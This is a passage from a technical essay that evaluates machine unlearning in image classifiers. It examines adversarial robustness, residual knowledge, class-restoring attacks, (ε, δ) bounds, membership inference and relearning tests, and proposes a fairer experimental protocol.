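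The boundary term, L_over, made little difference when the scattering term was off. Spotter scored 0.0115 without L_over and 0.0094 with it. L_over made a clear difference only when the scattering term was on, lowering the score from 0.049 to 0.020 in one setting, so in Spotter it mainly repairs damage that the scattering causes. With both terms off, Spotter's loss is essentially the same as DELETE's, yet DELETE scored 0.122, about ten times Spotter's 0.0115. Other settings, such as the learning rate, probably explain this gap, and they may also explain some of the differences between the other methods.

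### Whether nearby images are easier to attack

OU@ε uses an attack but does not measure adversarial accuracy. It attacks the original model with altered images of the forgotten class, solely to locate a region where the output may have changed. Measuring adversarial accuracy requires attacking the unlearned model with altered images of the retained classes. The two measures can disagree. In Hatami and colleagues' comparison, logit masking came within one point of the retrained model's accuracy under PGD, but a masked model has an OU@ε of zero, while Ha and colleagues' retrained model has an OU@ε of 0.238.

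Only three methods appear in both Ha and colleagues' table and the truck experiment. On Tran and Woo's ResNet50, Boundary Shrink was the most robust of the three, followed by random relabelling and then SalUn. OU@ε ranks them in the same order, by small margins, but accuracy on the nearest 2% reverses it. Clean accuracy near the forgotten class is therefore evidently not a safe substitute for measuring robustness with an attack.

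Before unlearning, images near the class to be forgotten are probably among the easiest to attack, because they lie close to a decision boundary. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that classes fall into groups whose members are easily affected by one another. For a photograph of an automobile, "truck" may therefore be the easiest wrong label for an attacker to produce.

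Forgetting trucks removes "truck" as a wrong answer that an attack on an automobile image can aim for, which should make automobiles harder to attack. But the decision-boundary explanation suggests that an approximate method may also put new boundaries near automobiles, which would make them easier to attack. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because no one appears to have attacked the retained images of a class-unlearned model and sorted the results by distance from the forgotten class.

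Existing measurements do not show whether forgetting a class makes nearby images easier to attack. Dolgova and Stich found that unlearned models lose more confidence in the right label on images closer to the forget set, but they did not attack the models, and lower confidence does not necessarily mean a smaller margin. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* comes closest to testing this. It found that attacks succeeded more often on images that deletion had left in sparse regions, but it removed individual images from adversarially trained networks rather than a whole class.

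Ha and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can reproduce their models, and the missing test would mostly require running PGD on them at several budgets. The test should include the original model with the forgotten class's logit masked, to separate the benefit of having one fewer wrong answer from the effect of changing the weights. It should also cover images far from the forgotten class, since SalUn lost clean accuracy there too.

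## Perturbed images that reveal what was supposedly forgotten

Attacks on retained images show whether unlearning has made a classifier easier to fool. Perturbing the forgotten images can also show whether the classifier has really forgotten them. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) report that an unlearned model may still correctly label slightly altered copies of a deleted photograph when a model retrained without that photograph gets them wrong. They call this residual knowledge, a term that first appeared in a workshop paper, *Are We Really Unlearning?* (2025). They illustrate the possible harm with someone who opts out of a payment system that uses face or palm recognition. An attacker might craft a perturbed picture that the system still accepts as that person.

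It is easy to confuse incomplete forgetting with lost robustness, because small perturbations expose both.

| | Right label after perturbation | Wrong label after perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Retained image | Desired result | Lost robustness, if the retrained model gets it right |
| Forgotten image | Incomplete forgetting, if the retrained model gets it wrong | Desired result, if the retrained model also gets it wrong |

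The comparison with a retrained model matters in both rows. In sample unlearning, the retrained model usually classifies the deleted image and many perturbed copies of it correctly, so an unlearned model that misclassifies those copies has removed more information than retraining would.

### Counting perturbed copies

Take a forgotten image x with true label y, an unlearned model m and a retrained model a. Let x′ be a random copy of x within distance τ. The residual knowledge around x is

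r_τ(x, y) = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y].

A value above 1 means that the unlearned model classifies the altered copies correctly more often than the retrained one does. To estimate this ratio, Hsu and colleagues make 100 altered copies of each forgotten image, run both models on the same copies and divide the unlearned model's count of correct labels by the retrained model's. They then average the ratios over the forget set.

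Suppose the unlearned model recognises 90 of the 100 copies of one photograph and the retrained model 60, so r = 1.5. For another photograph the counts are 40 and 80, so r = 0.5. The average is 1, which would suggest perfect unlearning, although neither photograph has an r close to 1. A single image can also skew the average. If the unlearned model recognises 30 copies of an image and the retrained model only one, r = 30. Adding that image to 99 others with r = 1 raises the average from 1 to 1.29.

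The ratio is undefined when the retrained model recognises none of the copies, which is always the case in class unlearning. Hsu and colleagues plot residual knowledge for class unlearning anyway, without explaining how they avoid dividing by zero.

They also write that r can equal 1 only if the two models are the same, which is wrong. Two models can each recognise 60 of 100 copies without recognising the same 60. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, one unlearned model recognised 88.9% of the unaltered forget images and the retrained model 89.8%, yet the two gave different labels to 15% of them.

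### Why disagreement is supposed to be inevitable

Hsu and colleagues offer a theorem to show that an unlearned and a retrained model will disagree on some perturbed inputs even if the unlearning method satisfies the (ε, δ) condition. The argument goes as follows:

1. Treat an image with d pixel values as a point in d dimensions, and scale it so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Draw one unlearned and one retrained model, and mark every point on the sphere where their labels differ. Assume that the marked points cover at least half of the surface.
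3. Widen the marked region to include every point within distance τ of a disagreement. By a result known as the isoperimetric inequality, the widened region covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)τ²/2) of the surface.
4. Multiply by 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which stands for the probability of drawing a model that unlearning and retraining produce with clearly different probabilities. (The full formula also has a factor of e^(−2ε) and an unspecified constant, which don't affect the points below.)

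The third step depends on the number of dimensions. On a three-dimensional sphere, widening a hemisphere by 0.05 increases its share of the surface only from 50% to 52.5%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions the same widening increases the share to at least 98.7%, so almost every point is close to a disagreement.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption in the second step. Nearly all points on the sphere look like random noise rather than photographs, so the theorem assumes that the two networks classify most noise differently. Hsu and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy with more than two classes, but they did not measure it, and it would fail if both networks classified most noise as "frog". Real photographs also occupy a tiny part of the sphere, so they could all lie in the 1.3% that the bound leaves out.

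The proof has a gap in the fourth step. The lemma used there shows that the probability in question is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), but the theorem requires it to be at least that large. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this value is 21%. The probability could still be zero under the lemma, so the theorem's lower bound remains unproved. Even if that bound held, a 21% probability would make the outcome "inevitable" only in a weak sense.

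The narrower claim, that two models can satisfy the condition and still disagree on perturbed images, is true for a simpler reason. Hsu and colleagues write that with ε and δ both zero the models are identical and cannot disagree. In fact only their distributions are identical. Two fair coins have the same distribution, and they land differently half the time. Two networks retrained on the same data with different random seeds meet the condition perfectly and will still disagree on some images, perturbed or not. (The condition does limit how much more often unlearning than retraining can yield a model that recognises a given perturbed image.)

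### The experiments

Hsu and colleagues mainly tested sample unlearning, using half the training images of one class in each dataset. On CIFAR-10, they unlearned 2,000 airplane images from a ResNet-18. They did the same with 100 airplane images in "small CIFAR-5", which has 200 training images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes. On ImageNet-100, they used a ResNet-50.

Hsu and colleagues obtained their main results with random noise, not an attack. They added a random number with standard deviation τ to every pixel value, so the whole change is about 55 times as long as the τ in the definition. The next table gives recognition rates for the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, with noise measured in brightness levels out of 255. NGD (noisy gradient descent) fine-tunes the network on the retain set and adds random noise to each update. RURK is the method Hsu and colleagues propose.

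| Model | No noise (%) | Noise of about 3 levels (%) | Noise of 8 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 89.8 | 85.2 | 73.3 |
| Original | 100.0 | 99.4 | 83.4 |
| RURK | 88.9 | 76.7 | 38.1 |
| NGD | 86.4 | 49.9 | 9.1 |

Dividing these rates gives the original model a ratio of 1.11 without noise, 1.17 at 3 levels and 1.14 at 8. These are modest values for a network that has forgotten nothing. (They are ratios of averages, which can differ somewhat from the average of ratios in the definition.)

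Ordinary fine-tuning and a variant that fine-tunes only the last layers did worst among the unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, with about as much residual knowledge as the original model. This is unsurprising, since after either method the network still labelled every unaltered forget image correctly, whereas a retrained network got about 91% right. Gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening scored below 1 even without noise, because they made the network mislabel 61% and 66% of the forget images, respectively.

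On small CIFAR-5 the worst performer was NTK, which treats the network as linear in its weights and estimates the retrained weights in one step. It had the second-smallest average distance from retraining on the usual scores, but at 8 levels of noise its network recognised 78.8% of the forget images, against 68.8% for the retrained one. The retrained network is a doubtful reference here, because Hsu and colleagues first trained the network on all of CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on the small data set, with or without the forget images. If they drew the small set from the CIFAR-10 training images, the "retrained" network had also been trained on the forget images.

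Hsu and colleagues write that selective synaptic dampening failed to suppress the forgotten knowledge on ImageNet-100, yet the resulting network mislabelled 90% of the forget images, compared with 13% for the retrained one. An average of ratios can exceed 1 despite this error rate if the retrained model recognises very few copies of some images.

They also counted the individual images with r above 1. For NGD on CIFAR-10, the share was 8.5% at about 3 levels of noise and 7% at 8 levels, which they take as evidence that residual knowledge is widespread. Without noise, the share was 0%. That can't be a full count, because their figures for errors and disagreements imply that the NGD model was right and the retrained model wrong on at least 96 of the 2,000 unaltered images. The count presumably leaves out images that the retrained model never recognised, which are the clearest cases of residual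 knowledge.

### Two retrained networks as a control

None of these figures measures how much two retrained networks would differ from each other. Hsu and colleagues list the retrained model's residual knowledge as exactly 1 and its disagreement as zero, but those values come from comparing a network with itself. They repeated the retraining in three trials, so they could have compared one retrained network with another using little extra computation.

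Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) provide a rough substitute in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, the networks' test error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which the two disagreed on test images. The forgotten airplanes are like test images for a retrained network, which misclassified 10.2% of them, so a second retrained network should disagree with it on about 8% to 10%. At 8 levels of noise, where its error was 26.7%, the expected disagreement is 21% to 27%.

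The original model disagreed with the retrained one on 10.2% of the unaltered images and 25.9% of the noisiest copies. By this measure, the original model, which has forgotten nothing, is about as close to the retrained model as a second retrained model would be. RURK and NGD disagreed with the retrained model on 53% and 80% of the noisiest copies, far outside the expected range. The rule is only approximate here, because Jiang and colleagues tested whole data sets rather than one class, did not add noise, and found that it held for some kinds of unfamiliar image but not others.

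Another problem with residual knowledge is that two equally good networks can both score above 1 against each other. Suppose network A recognises 90 copies of one image and 60 of another, while network B recognises 60 and 90. A's ratios against B are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08, and B's ratios against A have the same average. An average of ratios tends to exceed 1 when the counts vary by chance, so a value slightly above 1 is not evidence of incomplete forgetting.

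*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Andreou et al., 2025) found that unlearning results can vary considerably with the random seed. It argues for starting from several independently trained original models, because repeated unlearning runs from a single original don't capture the variation between originals.

### RURK

RURK, short for robust unlearning against residual knowledge, fine-tunes the original model to minimise

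(mean loss on the retain set) − λ · (mean loss on perturbed forget images that the model still recognises).

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to misclassify those perturbed images. Finding them requires an attack at every step, so in the main experiments Hsu and colleagues used one noisy copy of each forget image, whether or not the model still recognised the copy. Their implementation also subtracts the loss on the unaltered forget images.

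On CIFAR-10, RURK gave the unaltered forget images a weight of 0.03 and their noisy copies a weight of 0.00045, about 67 times less. The RURK paper credits the noisy copies for RURK's lower residual knowledge compared with NegGrad+, which subtracts the loss on unaltered forget images alone. But NegGrad+ used a weight of 0.001, so RURK also weighted the unaltered images 30 times as heavily, which might explain the difference without any noisy copies.

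RURK reduced clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, to 92.6% on test images, compared with 93.3% for retraining and 94.8% for the original model. Larger perturbations reduce accuracy more. On small CIFAR-5, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.10 lowered test accuracy from 95.1% to 87.8%, and raising λ from 0.03 to 0.10 lowered it from 93.8% to 76.9%.

RURK also overshoots. At 8 levels of noise, its network recognised 38% of the forgotten airplanes, about half the retrained network's 73%. An operator who unlearns to avoid retraining has no retrained model for comparison, so the method can reduce residual knowledge but has no way to stop it at 1. Hsu and colleagues regard values below 1 as more tolerable. That may not hold for privacy requests, because unusually high error can itself reveal a deletion.

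### Attacks that bring back a whole class

Random noise can miss perturbations that a deliberate attack would find. *RUB* (Xuan and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 15 unlearning methods for classifiers and image generators, uses the Unlearning Mapping Attack, which searches for a small change to a forgotten image that makes the unlearned model respond as the original model did. For the classifier tests, Xuan and Li removed a tenth of the classes from ResNet50s trained on three data sets. The table gives the share of forgotten images that the models still labelled correctly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the attacks.

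| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | CIFAR-100, attacked (%) | Tiny ImageNet, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random relabelling | 0 | 5.8 | 51.5 | 99.8 |
| SalUn | 0 | 7.1 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 8.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20.6 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

The most striking result came from ℓ1-sparse, which fine-tunes the network while pushing many of its weights towards zero. Its CIFAR-10 network recognised none of the forgotten images before the attack and almost all of them afterwards, which the usual scores would not have shown.

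The attack may not be recovering information about the forgotten images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, an attacker can usually make an undefended network give almost any label to almost any picture. If the same attack could make the network label frogs "airplane" as easily as it restored that label to the deleted airplanes, it would show only that the network can still produce the label. Xuan and Li did not run this comparison. A logit mask would also score 0% in every column, although it removes nothing from the weights.

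### Whether the same methods fail in both ways

Fine-tuning, random relabelling and SalUn were tested both in this benchmark and in the truck experiment, and both teams removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet50. The fine-tuned network had less than half of the retrained model's accuracy under FGSM in Tran and Woo's test, and the mapping attack restored practically every forgotten image. Random relabelling and SalUn left networks even less robust on the kept classes, but the mapping attack was far less effective against them than against the other approximate methods. Lost robustness and incomplete forgetting therefore don't always occur together, though the two teams used different settings and forgot different classes. No one appears to have measured both on the same networks.

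The noise results for NGD suggest that a method can score well on residual knowledge because it has lost robustness. NGD never trains on the forget images, so it has no direct way to single them out. If its network fails on 91% of noisy forgotten airplanes, it probably fails on most noisy airplanes, including those it was supposed to keep. Residual knowledge falls far below 1 in such a network, and Hsu and colleagues count this in NGD's favour, writing that it reduces residual knowledge more effectively than plain fine-tuning. Conversely, an unlearned model that withstands noise better than the retrained one would score above 1 even if it had forgotten the images completely.

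RURK may have the same side effect. Hsu and colleagues note that its loss resembles adversarial training in reverse, and they ask whether adversarial training might make unlearning harder. They report no adversarial accuracy on retained or test images, so RURK's effect on ordinary robustness is unknown. There is reason to expect some harm, because the method trains the network to mislabel noisy airplanes while half of the airplanes remain in the retain set, and the retain term protects only their unaltered versions.

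If test airplanes were affected as much as the forgotten ones, the RURK model's accuracy on them at 8 levels of noise would be 35 percentage points lower than the retrained model's. Airplanes are a tenth of the test set, so overall accuracy under noise would fall by about 3.5 points, and the damage could easily go unnoticed. PGD at 8/255 is too strong to reveal this damage in an undefended network, so testing for it would require attacking the retained airplanes separately, with much smaller perturbations.

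## Should robustness be used to score unlearning?

Tran and Woo concluded from the truck experiment that robustness should be "a critical metric for machine unlearning". They gave no formula for the score, and their paper supports two readings. They treat the retrained model as the optimal result, which suggests that a good score is one that matches it. They also count higher adversarial accuracy as better, which suggests that a good score is simply a high one. Only the first reading follows from the definition of unlearning. The argument for it is:

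1. A good unlearning method produces models like those that retraining produces.
2. Retrained models have a characteristic adversarial accuracy.
3. An unlearned model with a clearly different adversarial accuracy therefore shows poor unlearning.

The argument holds if "characteristic" means a range of values and "poor" means unlike retraining, but not if "poor" means that the model still contains the deleted data.

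### Whether retraining is the right target

The first premise is close to the definition of unlearning, but Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that some methods can't satisfy it when training happens in stages. They consider two linear regression models whose weights differ slightly because they were trained on the same two data sets in opposite orders. Gradient ascent on the forget set enlarges the difference. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps, so the two models can't both end up close to the same retrained model.

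Part of this result comes from gradient ascent. In the same linear setting, each step also multiplies the model's error on the forget set, so a long run moves almost any model away from any fixed target, whatever its history. The experiments are more informative because they used short runs. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on four data sets, varied where the forget set came in the sequence, and then unlearned it for one epoch. With gradient ascent on a Llama model of about a billion parameters, the average log-probability of the answers to be forgotten fell by 7.9 if the forget set had come first, but by only 0.2 if it had come last.

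This objection applies to methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent and Boundary Shrink. It is a weak objection to the truck experiment, because each original network was trained in a single stage with all the classes mixed. It matters more for a classifier pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. In that case, the retrained reference should go through the same stages in the same order.

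### What the (ε, δ) condition implies

Retraining with a new random seed gives different weights, and so a somewhat different adversarial accuracy. The second premise must therefore be about a distribution across retrained models. The (ε, δ) condition limits how far the distribution for unlearned models may differ from that one.

Fix the test images, the attack and the budget. Adversarial accuracy is then a function f of the model's weights. Take any set T of scores, such as all scores below 0.50, and let S be the set of models whose score is in T. The condition holds for every set of models, so it holds for S:

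Pr[f(unlearned) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(retrained) ∈ T] + δ,

and likewise with the two models exchanged. An attack with random starting points doesn't change this, because the inequality holds for each choice of starting points and so also on average. Hsu and colleagues state the general rule that the condition survives any further processing of the models.

Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and 5% of retrained models score below 0.50. The share of unlearned models that score below 0.50 must then be between (0.05 − 0.01)/1.105, or about 3.6%, and 0.05 × 1.105 + 0.01, or about 6.5%.

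The average scores must also be close. Applying the condition to a set of models and to its complement shows that no probability can differ between unlearning and retraining by more than

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

which is about 0.06 here. The average adversarial accuracies can then differ by at most six percentage points. Four of the five ResNet50 gaps in the truck experiment were at least 27 points, so if repeated runs gave similar averages, those methods could not satisfy the condition with these values. None of them comes with such a guarantee, however. The gaps would show that the methods approximate retraining poorly, but wouldn't contradict any promise.

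A mismatch can also set a lower bound on ε. Suppose 5% of retrained models and all unlearned models score below 0.50. Then 1 ≤ 0.05e^ε + 0.01, so ε must be at least ln 19.8, or about 3. A guarantee that weak would allow some property to be about 20 times as common after unlearning as after retraining.

A match is much weaker evidence, because small violations are hard to detect. An experimenter would need well over 3,000 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 6.5% from one of 5% at the usual 5% significance level. A robustness test can therefore show that a method is far from retraining, but it can't certify that ε is small.

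### Equal scores and different mistakes

Hsu and colleagues argue that unlearned and retrained models will disagree on some perturbed images even if they satisfy the condition. Such disagreement is compatible with the limit on the models' scores. For example, two models that each classify 5,200 of 10,000 attacked images correctly have the same adversarial accuracy, but both could be right on as few as 400 images, with exactly one of them right on each of the other 9,600.

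The condition also limits results on a single image, but only over repeated runs. If 60% of retrained models recognise a given perturbed photograph, then with the same ε and δ, between about 55% and 65% of unlearned models must recognise it. Any particular unlearned model may still disagree with any particular retrained one.

An (ε, δ)-unlearning guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 does limit how often an unlearned model and a retrained model may disagree. Suppose two independently retrained models give different labels to a perturbed image 20% of the time. Replacing one of them with an independently produced unlearned model can raise that rate to at most 0.20 × 1.105 + 0.01, or about 23%. Disagreement is therefore evidence against an unlearning method only if it clearly exceeds the disagreement between two retrained models.

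### What the score cannot show

Unlearning must match the robustness of retraining to be equivalent to it, but a match does not prove that the model has forgotten anything. In Hatami and colleagues' comparison, logit masking came within about one point of retraining under PGD, although it leaves every weight unchanged. They also measured how far apart the classes lie in the networks' features and found that several methods preserved more of the forgotten class's structure in the deep layers than retraining did.

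When the original and retrained models are equally robust, a robustness score cannot detect a failure to forget, because a method that left the original model unchanged would pass. This is likely to be common in sample unlearning, since deleting 200 ordinary photographs from a training set of 50,000 should hardly change a network's robustness.

A mismatch doesn't prove that deleted data remains in the model either. Further training on the retained images could make even a retrained network easier to fool. The mismatch would then be a side effect of the further training, since no deleted image had ever influenced the network. Under the broader definition in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, this network could still count as a good result.

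Higher adversarial accuracy doesn't always mean better unlearning. An operator could adversarially train a model after unlearning and push its adversarial accuracy well above the retrained model's without removing any more of the deleted data. When the robustness gap is used to score unlearning, it should be close to zero, and a large gap in either direction is equally a mismatch. The sign of the gap is still worth reporting, because an operator worried about attacks would prefer the more robust model.

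Finally, low adversarial accuracy may only reflect low clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy adds information only if the attack lowers the unlearned model's accuracy more than the retrained model's.

### Other measures of unlearning

Hsu and colleagues describe a practical form of certification based on "readout functions", quantities an observer can compute from a model. The observer checks whether a readout has nearly the same distribution for unlearned and retrained models. Accuracy, membership inference and relearning time are readouts, and adversarial accuracy can be another. Matching on one readout does not guarantee matching on the rest, so a readout's usefulness depends on which failures it can detect.

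Membership inference is the most direct test of privacy, but a weak attack can make a method look safe. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, trained 256 ResNet-18s on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images of one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They then compared two attacks. The baseline used one rule for all images. The stronger attack, U-LiRA, used a separate rule for each image:

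1. Collect the confidence in the image's right label from 128 models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it.
2. Convert each confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)) and fit a normal distribution to each group.
3. Compute the same quantity for the model under attack, and guess the group whose distribution makes it more likely.

Without any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB, or with a method that pushes weights towards zero, the baseline attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the baseline's.

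Averages can hide differences that appear when images are compared one at a time. Suppose that retrained models give one photograph's right label a confidence of 99% and another's 60%, while unlearned models give them 90% and 69%. The average is 79.5% in both cases. Adversarial accuracy is also an average, so it could stay the same even if a method made some images easier to attack and others harder. With enough models, one could record how often each image is still classified correctly under attack after retraining and after unlearning.

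The attack that needs less compute was still useful, because it ranked the methods in a similar order to U-LiRA. Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning can expose images nobody asked to delete. After unlearning with one method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, U-LiRA's confidence increased for nearly 70% of the retained images tested.

Distance between weights is harder to interpret. Reordering the units inside a network changes its weights but not what it computes, so two equivalent networks can be far apart. Results from Andreou and colleagues show that this measure may distinguish little in practice. They removed one person at a time from ResNet-18 face classifiers and averaged over five people and ten seeds. UNSIR, one of the methods in the table below, first damages the network's knowledge of the class and then repairs the rest.

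| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten person (%) | Weight distance from retraining | Difference in membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | – | – |
| Random relabelling | 0.0 | 32.0 | 0.04 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 2.0 | 31.6 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning | 29.2 | 31.5 | −0.05 |
| UNSIR | 89.4 | 32.3 | 0.00 |

UNSIR had the best membership score and almost the same weight distance as the other methods, but its network still recognised the forgotten person in 89% of test photographs. Plain accuracy on the forgotten person revealed a failure that the other two measures did not show.

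Comparing the models' output probabilities is better in principle, because it ignores how the weights are arranged. But the published figures for these ResNet-18s can't be right. Andreou and colleagues report average distances of up to 1.05 on photographs of the people who remained. Two models that are both correct on more than 97% of images can differ by at most about 1.01 under their formula.

Relearning tests check for knowledge that a model no longer displays. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* proposes training the unlearned model on the forget set again and summing how far its loss exceeds the lowest achievable value at each training step. If the losses are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and the lowest achievable value is 0.1, the delay is 1.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 3.2. Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better, but general damage to the model can lengthen it too. SalUn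 had a long delay on Tiny ImageNet, but after unlearning a random 30% of the images, its network correctly labelled only 57% of the retained training images, compared with 93% for retraining.

A relearning test also needs a comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten class, because good general features make any class easier to learn. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) subtract the retrained model's relearning score from the unlearned model's. To restore the class without photographs, they feed random feature vectors to the final layer, relabel those it classifies with the least confidence as the forgotten class, and retrain only that layer. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than retraining did.

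Adversarial accuracy on retained images has not become a standard measure of unlearning. The June 2026 SUPREME framework leaves it out, although users can add their own measures. Hatami and colleagues report it only in a supplementary table. Xuan and Li attack the forgotten images instead, and even Tran and Woo used other measures to judge the classifiers in their 2026 paper.

### A fairer test

An experiment that used robustness to compare unlearning methods would need the following steps:

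1. Train at least five original models and five retrained ones with the same settings but different seeds, and apply each unlearning method to every original.
2. Attack all the models at the same series of budgets, including one at which the retrained models keep about half of their clean accuracy.
3. Use PGD with many steps and several random starts, and confirm the results with AutoAttack.
4. Record clean accuracy on the same images, and report retained and forgotten classes separately.
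5. Fine-tune the original models on all the training data for as long as the unlearning method runs, as a control for the extra training.

In class unlearning, the experimenter should also mask the forgotten class in the original models and the fine-tuned controls, so that every model chooses among the same nine classes.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that an experimenter can't weaken it through poor tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, and the other uses differences between class scores, which helps when the usual loss gives no useful gradient. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square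 patches and needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. If the model classifies 60, 62, 65 and 70 of 100 images correctly under the separate attacks, its AutoAttack accuracy is at most 60%, and it is lower if another attack succeeds on any of those 60 images.

The next table illustrates the test with invented figures for a CIFAR-10 network that must forget one class. Each row gives the average for five networks on the nine retained classes. The last two columns split the gap into lower clean accuracy and extra damage from the attack.

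| Models (invented figures) | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Gap (points) | From clean accuracy | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93 | 49 | – | – | – |
| Original, masked | 93 | 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned control, masked | 93 | 41 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Method A | 92 | 40 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Method B | 84 | 41 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Method C | 93 | 54 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Suppose the five scores behind each average have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The difference between two averages is then uncertain by about ±3.2 points. The masked original matches retraining within that margin, although it has forgotten nothing. Method A is clearly less robust than retraining, but so is the control, which suggests that most of A's loss comes from extra training. Method B's gap comes entirely from its lower clean accuracy. Method C is more robust than retraining, which is still a mismatch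 even if the operator may welcome it.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, which recommends training several original models, gives the variance of an average score as

(1/I) · (σ_train² + σ_unlearn²/J),

where I is the number of original models and J the number of unlearning runs from each. The two σ² terms are the variance between originals and the variance between runs from the same original. Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points and 2 points. Ten runs from one original leave a standard error of about 3.1 points, while one run from each of ten originals leaves about 1.1.

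The number of original models needed depends on the unlearning method. To estimate clean accuracy on retained CIFAR classes with a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide, random relabelling required about two originals. Selective synaptic dampening, whose results varied far more between originals, required about 1,400 on average. Retrained models usually varied less than unlearned ones. These figures are only for clean accuracy, so an experimenter would need a pilot study to estimate how much accuracy varies under attack.

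### Scoring without a retrained model

A practical objection to comparing against a retrained model is that operators use unlearning to avoid retraining. An operator who already had a retrained model would deploy it.

Researchers comparing methods on small data sets have time to retrain the models they need. In the experiments with multiple seeds, training a ResNet-18 took about 16 minutes on average, so retraining twenty models would take less than six hours. Adversarially trained networks would take several times longer. Other strict tests also require retrained models, and U-LiRA needs hundreds.

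Benchmark results may not transfer to an operator's own network. SalUn's robustness gap was 40 points in one experiment and under three in another, so a good result under one set of conditions is weak evidence of a good result under others.

An operator can always attack the model before and after unlearning. A large drop in robustness is a reason not to release the new model, regardless of how robust a retrained model would be. For class unlearning, the original model with the forgotten class masked is again the better baseline. This comparison measures only the side effects of unlearning, so the operator needs a separate test of forgetting.

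Many operators also retrain from scratch occasionally, for instance to add new data. If they first retrain on the old data without the deleted images, they can attack both that model and the unlearned one and compare the results. The comparison comes too late for deletions already made, but it shows whether the same method is safe to use for later ones.
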